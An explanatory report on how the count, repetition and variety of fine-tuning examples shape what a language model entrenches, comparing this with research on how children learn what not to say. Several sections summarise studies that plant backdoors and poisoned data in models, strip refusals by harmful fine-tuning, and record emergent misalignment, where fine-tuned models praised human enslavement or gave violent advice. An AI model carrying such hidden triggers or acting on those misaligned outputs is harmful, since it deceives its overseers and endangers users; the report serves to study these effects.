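# How the number, repetition and variety of examples decide what fine-tuning entrenches in a language model

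## What does it mean for fine-tuning to entrench a behaviour?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a format or declines dangerous requests. Attackers, and researchers who study attacks, also use it to make models behave harmfully. Today's leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) before fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a fine-tuning study by the AI company Thinking Machines, while a fine-tuning set may hold a few hundred or a few thousand short texts.

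A set this small sometimes makes no difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples chosen to pass on a habit of answering in German, and the model never answered in German. Yet in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden fault in a model with only 250 documents scattered through the billions of words of its original training data. The number of examples alone evidently does not determine whether a model acquires a behaviour.

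In this report, an entrenched behaviour is a trained behaviour that a model is likely to produce, that extends to untrained cases and that survives later contrary training. Models need their own definition because the word "entrenchment" comes from research on child language. There it names the proposal that each time children hear a word in its usual patterns, the patterns they haven't heard with that word become less acceptable to them. A related proposal, statistical pre-emption, attributes this effect mainly to hearing another form where the unheard one would have worked.

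### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. A fine-tuning example usually consists of a prompt and a response, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that the response becomes more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write this as maximising the summed log-probability of the response tokens. With the sign reversed, the sum is the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

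loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the response in order. Each token adds its surprisal to the loss. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. An example therefore changes the model most while the model still gives it a low probability. Once a refusal has become nearly certain, further copies of it barely change the weights.

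Training proceeds in batches. The computer calculates the loss on one batch of examples, works out which way each weight should move to reduce it, and makes one update. The learning rate sets the size of the update. A full pass over the training set is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a training set of 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 updates per epoch. In the emergent-misalignment experiments in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) computed the loss only on the model's side of the exchange. They trained each model for one epoch on 5,400 pieces of code in batches of 128, which came to 43 updates. With so few updates, the placing of examples could matter as well as their number, because ten refusals contribute to only one update if they are all in the same batch, but to ten if each is in a different batch.

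Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced, keeps the original weights frozen. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), to a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, so the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the addition has no effect until the first update. Hu and colleagues give GPT-3's width as 12,288. A square matrix W of that width has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have 98,304 when r = 4.

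Many experiments on entrenchment use LoRA because it costs less than full fine-tuning, so their example counts may not fully carry over to full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA learned less of the new material but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Thinking Machines later found that a well-configured adapter matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but does worse when the data exceed its capacity, and that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A figure such as "200 examples were enough" is therefore hard to interpret without the method and the learning rate.

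### Four quantities inside "frequency"

Saying that a behaviour appeared "often" in a model's training can mean any of four things. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests and assembles 1,000 examples, of which 100 are refusals and 900 are ordinary helpful answers. The refusals cover ten kinds of request, such as phishing emails, weapons and stalking, with ten examples of each. The batch size is 50. The table shows this starting set and four ways of changing it.

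| Training set | Distinct refusals | Passes | Refusals processed, with repeats | Share of the data | Kinds of request | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Starting set, three passes | 100 | 3 | 300 | 10% | 10 | 60 |
| Three times as many examples, all new | 300 | 1 | 300 | 10% | 10 | 60 |
| Starting set plus 9,000 ordinary answers | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 200 |
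| 100 refusals, all of phishing emails | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 1 | 20 |

The same loose description of the data can fit training runs that differ in the number of distinct examples, the number of passes, the examples' share of the data and the number of situations covered. The runs in the rows for three passes and for three times as many examples both process 300 refusals over 60 updates, at the same share of the data. They differ only in whether the additional refusals are repeated or new, so comparing them isolates the value of a new example relative to a repeated one. Linguists have terms for part of this distinction. Token frequency is how many times a pattern occurs, including repeats, and type frequency is how many different items or situations it occurs in. The set with only phishing refusals has the same token frequency as the starting set but a tenth of its type frequency.

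No experiment can change the share of refusals by itself, because share is a ratio. Lowering it means either using fewer refusals in a training set of the same size, or keeping the number of refusals fixed and adding other examples, which also increases the number of updates, as in the row with 9,000 added answers. Clarke and colleagues ran both designs. To control for the longer training, they also trained the model on the planted examples alone for as many updates as the largest mixture required.

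"Distinct" is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. In another of their experiments, the researchers took the training answers from a list of 208 obsolete bird names and made larger sets by pairing the same names with reworded requests. Six hundred such examples are 600 different texts, but they contain at most 208 different answers and arguably a single situation, somebody asking for the name of a bird. Whether these count as 600 examples or one example with variations depends on what the model is supposed to learn from them.

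### Three tests of an entrenched behaviour

The likelihood test measures how often the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts of the kind the developer had in mind. Researchers sample answers and report a percentage, but this measure is coarse near 100 per cent. Refusals with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 will both look like 100 per cent in a few dozen samples, although the loss is a hundred times smaller in the second case. For a finer measure, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) recorded the log-probability of bad answers as well as the answers the model gave.

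The reach test checks whether the behaviour extends to cases outside the training set. A model trained to refuse to write phishing emails passes if it also refuses to forge an invoice. The behaviour can also extend too far. A model that won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program has overgeneralised.

To test whether a behaviour survives, experimenters train the model again on data that works against the behaviour and measure how much of it remains. The later data may contain direct opposites, such as compliance where there were refusals, or only harmless material on other subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, call erosion by harmless material "wash-out". Experimenters can measure survival by how often the behaviour still appears after a fixed amount of later training, or by how much training it takes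 to reduce that rate. Neither measure shows whether the old behaviour would return quickly if someone trained it again, an effect that *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives from a mathematical model of fine-tuning.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study from OpenAI, distinguish generalisation beyond the training tasks from persistence, which they define to include resistance to both hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ask how deeply a model holds a false fact implanted by training. They look at whether the fact affects related reasoning, whether it withstands challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements. Their challenges are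 arguments and instructions within a conversation. A fact could withstand all of these and still be lost under further training, which is a reason to test survival under further training separately.

A behaviour can pass one test and fail another because the loss measures only how probable the training responses are, given the training prompts. It does not measure what the model does on other prompts or after later training, and many different settings of the weights can fit the same examples equally well. De la Fuente and Conmy, for example, trained a model on mathematics questions with boxed final answers, then asked it for gift advice and technical instructions. "Always box the answer" and "box the answer in mathematics" fit that training set equally well, so a low loss did not show which rule the model had learned. The model mostly left the other answers unboxed, which means the behaviour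 was likely on mathematics questions but had almost no reach beyond them. For a similar reason, a behaviour can be likely and have wide reach without surviving later training. Two models may refuse the same requests today even though a small change to the weights would make only one of them comply, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning selects the sturdier one.

### The behaviours and how researchers score them

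Refusal of harmful requests is the most common subject of these experiments. Souly and colleagues took harmful questions from an existing collection, StrongReject, and prepared both a refusal and a harmful answer for each. After training, they tested the model on questions not used in training and had GPT-4o classify each response as refusal or compliance. Those two categories hide partial refusals, which Jagadeesh and colleagues also count. They check everyday conversations too, which is sensible because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful questions.

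A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. To create one, Souly and colleagues mixed three kinds of example. The planted (or poisoned) examples paired a harmful question and a trigger phrase with a harmful answer. Contrastive clean examples share the task and format of the planted ones but lack both the trigger and the behaviour; here, they paired harmful questions with refusals. The rest were ordinary harmless instructions. The attack success rate is the percentage of test prompts with the trigger that produce the unwanted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the percentage of prompts without the trigger that don't produce it, and near-trigger accuracy is the same figure for prompts with a similar but wrong phrase. The researchers always used equal numbers of planted and contrastive examples, so doubling one also doubled the other,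 which affects any count taken from the experiment.

Backdoors are designed to fail the likelihood test on ordinary prompts, so a fair test adds the trigger to those prompts. The planted examples also don't have to display the behaviour. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained on lists of numbers that a model had written when told to answer in German. No training response contained a German word, and the trigger was the user name Michael. They then gave unrelated prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without that name.

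Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the original case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code, and the model sometimes gave violent advice or praised the enslavement of humans in conversations unrelated to code. This differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly hostile. Of the three tests, emergent misalignment concerns reach, because the training set contains no instance of the behaviour that the researchers score.

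Scoring emergent misalignment takes more judgement than scoring a refusal. Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent ones. A usual rule, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adopts from earlier work, counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein object that the eight questions were selected for their interesting answers, and that the rate of misaligned answers was much lower on 48 questions fixed in advance. They instead have a judge score the model's completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10, compare the average with that of a model trained on secure code, and count only a statistically significant gap.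 This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning might do, but it makes their results hard to compare with a plain percentage of bad answers.

### Instilling and overriding

The number of examples needed to instil a behaviour that a model rarely shows may differ from the number needed to override one it already has, as when compliance replaces refusal or refusal replaces a planted fault. Both numbers are thresholds on a chosen test, for a given model and training method. The number needed to override a behaviour also depends on how the model learned it. A habit of refusing learned from a hundred phishing refusals and one learned from a wide range of requests may look equally firm until the model is trained to comply.

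Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts, so it can directly make a bad answer less likely. Fine-tuning on example responses has no way to mark an answer as wrong. It can override a bad answer only by making something else more likely, which lowers the bad answer's probability because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. A developer who wants a model to stop doing one thing therefore has to show it doing another. It is unclear whether examples of any good behaviour will work, or only examples of a competing answer to the same request.

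## How do children learn what not to say without being corrected?

A child learning to speak has much the same problem as a model learning from example responses. The sentences children hear show them what people say, but not what people would never say. Yet children learn general patterns and where those patterns stop applying. A child who knows "the ball rolled" and "the man rolled the ball" can turn "the vase broke" into "Daddy broke the vase" without having heard it. The same step turns "the baby laughed" into "Mom laughed the baby", an error in English that linguists call overgeneralisation.

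The linguist C. L. Baker set out the puzzle in 1979. Children have never heard "Mom laughed the baby", but they have never heard most grammatical sentences either, so absence alone cannot rule a sentence out. Melissa Bowerman, whose 1988 paper made the problem widely known, kept diary records of children making such errors. Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, quotes several of them, including "I'm just gonna fall this on her" and, from a child who wanted a clip earring removed, "How do you unsqueeze it?"

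Adults rarely correct these errors openly. Boyd and Goldberg (2011), in *Learning What NOT to Say*, remark that a mother who hears "Me loves you, Mommy" will probably hug the child and not correct the grammar. Parents do often rephrase, as when a father answers "my momma cry" with "mommy cried". Boyd and Goldberg cite a study of five two-year-olds in which adults rephrased up to two thirds of the children's errors, though four of the five parents had been to college and the tape recorder may have encouraged them to rephrase more. Rephrasing probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ambridge notes that adults reject "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", although "chuckle" is so rare that hardly anyone can have made this mistake and heard a parent correct it. Adults also reject similar sentences with invented verbs they have just learned.

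### What each proposal counts

Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks proposed entrenchment in 1995. In their account, once a child has learned a sentence pattern for a verb, that pattern tends to block the child from using the verb creatively in other patterns. Each further use strengthens the block, whatever the sentence is about. "The baby laughed", "Don't laugh" and "Who's laughing?" would all make "Mom laughed the baby" a little less acceptable.

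Under Adele Goldberg's statistical pre-emption, less of what children hear counts as evidence. Learners become less likely to use a form only when they repeatedly hear another form where they might have expected the first. "Mom made the baby laugh" counts as evidence against "Mom laughed the baby" because it describes the same event, but "The baby laughed" doesn't count because it mentions nobody causing the laughter. The idea comes from the study of single words, where "went" blocks "goed". Extending it to sentences takes more care because two sentence patterns seldom mean exactly the same thing. The pre-emption is called statistical because a speaker may choose one pattern for a subtle reason, or by mistake, and only a consistent choice over many occasions suggests that the other is unavailable. A parent's rephrasing is a special case, in which the competing form immediately follows the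 error.

Every sentence that counts towards pre-emption also counts towards entrenchment, because "Mom made the baby laugh" is itself a use of "laugh". *Preemption versus entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015) describes the pre-empting evidence as a subset of the entrenching evidence, and often a very small one. It puts the "made the baby laugh" pattern at 0.4 per cent of the speech that children hear.

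Pre-emption is also harder for the learner, who has to recognise when one form has taken another's place. Bowerman doubted that children could do this. Competing forms can differ in meaning. "John stood the baby up" suggests that John used his hands, while "John made the baby stand up" could mean that he gave an order. Where a child might say "unsqueeze", adults say "loosen", "release" or "let go", and none of these means the reverse of squeezing. Many near-equivalents also coexist, and people don't stop saying "unwrap" because they hear "take the wrapper off".

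*The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* lists a third suggestion, from Steven Pinker, that sentence patterns have their own meanings and children stop using a verb in patterns whose meanings don't suit it. On this account, "Mom laughed the baby" is wrong because the pattern implies direct physical causation, and laughter comes from within. Meaning surely narrows the possibilities and could explain how adults judge invented verbs, but it seems to be no help with some pairs that Boyd and Goldberg give. A magician can banish a woman but can't "vanish" her, and a boy can be "the sleepy boy" but hardly "the asleep boy". Learners must pick up restrictions like these from how people use the words.

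### How an absence becomes evidence

Both proposals depend on treating a missing form as informative, and a short calculation shows how informative it can be. Suppose that a verb follows one of two rules. Under the narrow rule it appears only in form B, such as "made the baby laugh". Under the broad rule it appears equally often in form B and in form A, such as "laughed the baby". The learner hears the verb n times, always in form B. The narrow rule gives this outcome a probability of 1. The broad rule gives each use a probability of ½, and so the whole run a probability of (½)ⁿ. The evidence favours the narrow rule by the ratio of the two:

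P(n uses of B | narrow) ÷ P(n uses of B | broad) = 1 ÷ (½)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

Five uses favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1, and ten by 1,024 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this ratio by the odds they started with. A learner who initially thought the broad rule a hundred times more likely would favour the narrow rule by about ten to one after ten uses.

Few verbs divide so evenly between two forms. If the broad rule implies form A on a fraction p of occasions, each use of B multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ (1 − p), and n uses multiply them by

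(1 ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ

If a form would be rare anyway, its absence from a few examples is only weak evidence that it isn't allowed. When p is 0.01, ten uses favour the narrow rule by only 1.1 to 1, and it takes about 690 uses to reach 1,024 to 1.

Entrenchment and pre-emption correspond to different choices of n and p. A child might hear a verb 1,000 times, including ten sentences in which somebody causes the event and the speaker always uses "made". A learner who relies on pre-emption counts only those ten sentences, where form A would also have worked. With p at ½, this learner favours the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1. A learner who relies on entrenchment counts all 1,000 uses, whatever their meaning. The broad rule would have produced form A in about five of them, so p is 0.005 and this learner also favours the narrow rule, by about 150 to 1.

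The two learners differ on a verb such as "sneeze". Suppose the child also hears this verb 1,000 times, but nobody ever makes anyone sneeze or moves anything by sneezing. The learner who relies on pre-emption has no relevant occasions and stays undecided. The learner who relies on entrenchment, using the same p as before, again rejects form A by 150 to 1.

English speakers behave more like the undecided learner. Boyd and Goldberg collected sentences that use common verbs in patterns where they rarely appear: a woman "prayed her way" through her friends' incomprehension, a dinosaur "swam his friends to the mainland", and somebody "sneezed the house in". "Pray" and "swim" are frequent verbs, so entrenchment should have made these uses sound bad. Pre-emption doesn't rule them out, because the verbs' ordinary uses never competed with them.

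Anatol Stefanowitsch's 2008 refinement has the same problem. He suggested that learners compare how often a verb appears in a pattern with how often it would by chance. In a corpus of 136,551 verbs, "say" occurred 3,333 times and the pattern of "Dad told Sue something nice" 1,824 times. If verbs and patterns combined at random, "say" would appear in that pattern about 44.5 times (1,824 × 3,333 ÷ 136,551). It never did, so a learner could conclude that "Dad said Sue something nice" is wrong. Boyd and Goldberg object that the same calculation would rule out every novel use of a common verb in a common pattern. It is also no help with rare verbs in rare patterns, where the expected number is already close to zero.

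Nobody thinks children do these sums consciously. In the simple neural networks that Ambridge and colleagues describe, strengthening the connection from "laugh" to the patterns it occurs in necessarily weakens its connection to the rest. A network can therefore show entrenchment without any inference from the patterns that are absent. Similar competition occurs when language models are fine-tuned, and it can have unwelcome results.

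### Experiments with competing forms

Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *How Children Constrain Their Argument Structure Constructions*, taught two invented verbs to each of 96 children, in equal groups aged two and a half, four and a half, and six or seven. Every child learned one verb with an object, as in "Ernie's meeking the car", and the other without. Half of the children also heard each verb in an alternative pattern that they could use to answer a later question. For instance, a child who had heard the passive could answer "What's happening with the car?" with "It's getting meeked", without overgeneralising the verb to "It's meeking". Hearing the alternatives reduced overgeneralisation from the age of four and a half, but not among the youngest children. According to Boyd and Goldberg, six- and seven-year-olds who had heard both "The cow is chamming" and "Ernie's making the cow cham"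 were less than half as likely to say "Ernie chammed the cow" as those who had heard only the first.

Pre-emption predicts this result, but the result also has a weaker interpretation. The children might have used the alternative because it was fresh in memory, without having concluded that "chammed the cow" was wrong.

Entrenchment also had support from the same period. Brooks, Tomasello and two co-workers found that children accept "vanish" with an object more readily than "disappear". "Disappear" is the more common verb, so children have had more opportunity to learn its usual pattern. Boyd and Goldberg explain the finding differently. In a 400-million-word corpus of American English, "make something disappear" is ten times as frequent as "make something vanish", so "disappear" also has the more frequent alternative phrasing. The finding fits both proposals equally well.

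Boyd and Goldberg's own experiments separate the two more clearly. They used English adjectives such as "asleep", "afraid" and "afloat", which sound odd before a noun. Adults first watched the experimenter describe twelve scenes. They then saw two labelled animals on a screen, one of which moved towards a star, and said which one had moved. They could put the label before the noun ("the sleepy cow") or after it ("the cow that's sleepy"). Some labels were invented, and some of those, such as "ablim" and "adax", resembled "asleep". The three experiments, each with about twenty participants, differed only in the twelve descriptions. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the label came before the noun.

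| What participants heard beforehand | "asleep" type | "sleepy" type | Invented, like "ablim" | Other invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No words like "ablim" | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| "The pig that was ablim", six sentences | 14 | 90 | 24 | 94 |
| "The fox that was ablim and proud of itself", six sentences | 31 | 94 | 89 | 99 |

Hearing six sentences, three for each of two invented adjectives, cut participants' use of such words before a noun from 62 to 24 per cent. The experimenter could have said "the ablim pig", so the choice to put the adjective after the noun was informative. In the third experiment, participants also heard two invented adjectives three times each after the noun, but the experimenter had no choice about the order. "Ablim" was paired with "proud of itself", which English doesn't allow before a noun, so participants could learn nothing about "ablim" from its position.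 They put such words before the noun 89 per cent of the time. All the rates were higher in this experiment than in the first, perhaps because the other example sentences made that order more prominent, but the difference between 24 and 89 per cent is too big for this to explain. If only the number of uses mattered, the second and third experiments should have had similar results.

Participants also extended the restriction to two similar invented adjectives they had not heard. They put these before a noun 28 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the two they had heard, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Six examples were enough for these adults, but they already knew how "asleep" and "afraid" behave and only had to recognise "ablim" as another word of the kind. Boyd and Goldberg presume that children learning the restriction for the first time need more examples.

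### Frequencies that rise together

Studies of natural vocabulary gave less consistent results. *The retreat from overgeneralization in child language acquisition* (Ambridge, Pine and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the evidence and concluded that errors become rarer, and sound worse, as both pre-empting and entrenching forms become more frequent. Three years later, *Preemption versus entrenchment* reported support only for entrenchment.

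For that study, 72 children aged five to six, 72 aged nine to ten and 72 adults rated sentences such as "Daddy giggled the baby" on a five-point scale of sad to happy faces. The sentences covered nine patterns, so that the results would not depend on one kind of error. The researchers used a 200-million-word corpus of British television subtitles to estimate how often each verb occurs overall, as a measure of entrenchment, and how often it occurs in the pattern closest in meaning to the error, as a measure of pre-emption. Frequency in the competing pattern made no difference at any age. Higher overall frequency made errors sound worse to the nine- and ten-year-olds, by 0.13 points per unit of log frequency, and to the adults, by 0.16 points. It had no detectable effect on the youngest children.

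The result is weaker evidence against pre-emption than it appears. Each pattern had only four unacceptable verbs, too few to show whether pre-emption works for some kinds of error and not others. The researchers also measured a verb's frequency in a particular pattern less accurately than its overall frequency, and the error was large enough that it could hide a real effect. Overall frequency requires only a count of the verb, but they estimated frequency in a pattern by classifying a random sample of 100 sentences for each verb. If a verb appears in the "made the baby laugh" pattern 0.4 per cent of the time, about two in three such samples will contain no example of that use.

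A more general difficulty is that common verbs tend to be common in every pattern, including the competing one. In two earlier studies that Ambridge and colleagues cite, the correlations between the measures of entrenchment and pre-emption were 0.7 and 0.9. Regression can in principle estimate the effect of one measure while holding the other constant, but at a correlation of 0.9 hardly any verbs are high on one and low on the other, so the estimates become unreliable. The 2015 study avoided this by analysing each measure separately. This makes the estimates stable, but an apparent effect of entrenchment may include some pre-emption.

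Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, reanalysed data from five papers that had seemed to contradict one another, replacing raw frequencies with a measure of how strongly each verb is attracted to a pattern. For sentences such as "She poured the cup with water", entrenchment and pre-emption each had an effect in nearly every analysis when tested alone, but very few analyses could separate their effects. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure*, a 2020 study, extended the question to English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and the Mayan language K'iche'. Entrenchment and pre-emption together predicted ratings in four of the five languages, but because the frequencies behind the two overlapped, the researchers could not say which was responsible.

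Verbs with "un-" make it easier to separate entrenchment from pre-emption, because the competitor is a different word. Hearing "squeeze" should entrench the verb against "unsqueeze", whereas hearing "release" or "loosen" should pre-empt "unsqueeze". In his 2012 study, Ambridge asked 18 people in each of three age groups to rate "un-" forms of 48 verbs. They rated the unacceptable forms lower when the plain verb was more frequent, and also when its alternatives were. The 2018 reanalysis, which added a new experiment with adults, also found separate effects of entrenchment and pre-emption. Pooling all their studies, Ambridge and colleagues judged both effects reliable, with pre-emption apparently growing stronger with age. They suspect that both are by-products of learners' attempts to express meanings, rather than mechanisms in their own right.

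The other solution is to invent a language in which the frequencies don't rise together. Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, in *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, taught such a language to 80 English-speaking adults. Each sentence consisted of a verb and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". Over 192 training sentences, one verb, "chila" (bounce), appeared 64 times and only with "gos". A second verb appeared 64 times and only with "kem", and a third appeared 32 times with each. Two groups heard each combination of verb and particle the same number of times, but the particles had different meanings for each group. For the pre-emption group, both particles meant that someone was performing the action on something, so "chila kem" would have worked equally well wherever they heard "chila gos". For the entrenchment group, "gos" meant that someone performed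 the action and "kem" that it simply happened, as in "the ball dropped", so they had no reason to expect "chila kem" where they heard "chila gos".

The participants then rated "chila kem", which they had never heard, and "panjol kem", which contained a verb new to them. If they had learned a restriction from 64 uses of "chila", they should have rated "chila kem" lower than "panjol kem". The pre-emption group did, with a Bayes factor of about 139, meaning the ratings were about 139 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. In the entrenchment group the Bayes factor was 0.09, which favours no effect by about eleven to one. The participants' own sentences followed a similar pattern.

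*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara and colleagues, 2023) brings together five such studies with adults and children. Some used nouns, such as "squeako", in place of verbs. All five showed pre-emption but none showed entrenchment, and three gave evidence against it.

These experiments are the best evidence on the dispute because the number of uses was the same in the two groups and only the competition between forms differed. The results also fit the earlier calculation. A learner who ignored meaning would have rejected "chila kem" in both groups, while one who counted only the occasions when "kem" would have fit the meaning would have rejected it in just one. Still, experiments with a few hundred training sentences can't rule out a weak effect that builds up over years and many thousands of uses, and the "un-" studies did find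 a separate effect of overall frequency. That effect might be pre-emption that the researchers failed to count. The more often people talk about squeezing things, the more often they probably talk about letting go of them, using more expressions than a list of synonyms can include. Researchers can test this further with language models because they can choose which sentences the models learn from.

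### Variety and repetition

Children can overextend a pattern only once they have learned to apply it to new verbs. That learning depends on type frequency, the number of different items in which the pattern occurs. English speakers hear "-ed" on thousands of different verbs and attach it to any new one. Token frequency, which includes repeats, entrenches individual forms, including exceptions to the pattern. "Went" belongs to a single verb, and nobody models new past tenses on it, but people hear it so often that "goed" doesn't replace it. Irregular forms with fewer repetitions are less secure, so "weeped" is a more likely slip than "keeped".

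In the Bayesian calculation, experience with many verbs sets the learner's starting odds, and repeated uses of one verb shift them. If one in five known verbs keeps to a single form, the odds in favour of the narrow rule for a new verb start at 1 to 4, and five pre-empting uses raise them to 8 to 1. If only one in a hundred does, the same five uses leave the broad rule ahead by about 3 to 1, and it takes ten uses to favour the narrow rule by 10 to 1. A learner therefore needs more examples to learn an exception when the general pattern is stronger.

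Perek and Goldberg (2015) found that adults learning an artificial language tended to use verbs in whichever construction suited the situation, even verbs they had met in only one construction, especially when at least a minority of the verbs had appeared in both. Poor memory was probably not the reason, because a second experiment showed that participants could learn which verb had gone with which construction. Perek and Goldberg (2017) later found that people extend a verb more readily when the new use expresses their message better, and that pre-emption makes them less likely to do so.

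Varied examples can teach a pattern better when they are spread unevenly. Casenhiser and Goldberg (2005) showed children aged five to seven short films paired with an invented sentence pattern, which meant that something appeared in a place. The children heard sixteen sentences containing five invented verbs. For one group, one verb appeared in eight of the sentences and the other four in two each. For another, the verbs were spread more evenly. The group with the dominant verb better understood the pattern with verbs they had never heard, although both groups heard the same number of verbs and sentences. Goldberg explains this by saying that the repeated verb gives children a clear case to which they can relate the others, much as "give" does for "give her a book". But children don't always need a dominant verb, since they also learn the ordinary English sentence with a subject, a verb and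 an object, in which no single verb stands out in this way.

How many exceptions can a pattern have before children stop treating it as a rule? Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, which he set out in full in 2016, gives an exact answer. A rule that covers N items remains productive as long as the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N ÷ ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 items, ln N is about 4.6, so the rule tolerates about 22 exceptions.

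Yang derives the limit from the time it takes to find the right form. Suppose that a speaker checks a list of exceptions, starting with the most common, before applying the rule. To produce a regular word, the speaker must first go through the whole list, which takes e steps. Without a rule, the speaker would store all N words in one list, also ordered by frequency. Word frequencies typically follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The average search through the full list then takes about N ÷ ln N steps. The rule saves time only if e is smaller than this, so N ÷ ln N is the limit on e.

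The tolerated share of exceptions shrinks as vocabulary grows, from about 4 in 10 to 22 in 100 and 145 in 1,000. A child could therefore adopt a rule while their vocabulary is small and give it up later, even if the proportion of exceptions never changed. This would be another way to recover from overgeneralisation, without entrenchment or pre-emption of individual verbs. Repetition's only role in the limit is to determine the order of the list.

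Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the principle in 2016 with nine invented nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. When five nouns took a regular ending and four were exceptions, children used the regular ending on nearly all new nouns. When three were regular and six were exceptions, they seldom did. Adults instead tended to use the regular ending about as often as they had heard it.

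Critics question the assumptions behind the formula as well as its predictions. The limit depends on speakers searching a list word by word before they apply a rule, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Goldberg has argued that a companion principle requires too much evidence for a new generalisation. Under that principle, learners should extend a pattern to a whole class of N words only if there are no more than N ÷ ln N words they haven't heard in it. For a class of 100, they would need to hear the pattern with about 78. The adults in the artificial-language experiments used verbs in constructions they hadn't heard them in, even when only a minority of verbs had alternated. Yang can reply that the principle describes children, and that adults learn differently. Graded behaviour is also hard to explain with a sharp threshold. Before any relevant training, Boyd and Goldberg's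 participants put words like "ablim" before a noun less often than other invented words but far more often than "asleep", as if they were partly applying the restriction.

To test the principle outside the laboratory, a researcher must also decide which items belong to the class. Ten exceptions are too many for a rule over 30 verbs, where the limit is 8.8, but not for a rule over 40, where it is 10.8. The researcher can therefore get either result by including or excluding ten doubtful verbs. Counting the variety in a fine-tuning set requires the same kind of decision, as with the reworded questions about bird names.

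## Do language models learn from competing forms in the same way?

Researchers can test whether language models learn from competing forms by training one model on a collection of text and another on the same text with every sentence containing "made the baby laugh" removed, then comparing the probability each model gives to "Mom laughed the baby". If statistical pre-emption works in models, the model trained without the competing form should give that sentence a higher probability.

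Two studies disagree about whether language models learn what to avoid from competing forms, much as people do. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, concluded that they do. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, found no such effect for individual verbs, and some evidence that the competing form makes models more likely to use the form they should avoid. The studies used different training methods, but much of the disagreement comes from what they measured.

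### Preferences that follow the competitor

Guo and colleagues assembled 120 items, each a verb with a choice of two sentence patterns. Eighty were datives, such as "give" and "donate". "She gave the flowers to the teacher" and "She gave the teacher the flowers" are both fine, but "She donated the museum the paintings" sounds wrong beside "She donated the paintings to the museum". Twenty items were causatives such as "laugh" and "break", and twenty were locatives such as "pour" and "load". The researchers wrote five pairs of sentences for each verb and measured how much more surprising the unusual pattern was to a model than the usual one:

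gap = surprisal per word of the unusual form − surprisal per word of the usual form

The surprisals are in bits, so each additional bit halves a probability. If both versions of a sentence have eight words, a gap of one bit per word makes the usual version 2⁸, or 256, times as probable as the other.

They also counted how often each verb occurs in each pattern in large collections of text, and turned the counts into a pre-emption score:

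score = (uses in the usual form + 1) ÷ (uses in both forms + 2)

A verb that occurs 98 times in its usual form and never in the other scores 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. A verb that occurs only three times, always in its usual form, scores 0.8, because three uses are weaker evidence. A verb used equally often in both forms scores 0.5. The measure of entrenchment is the logarithm of the verb's total frequency.

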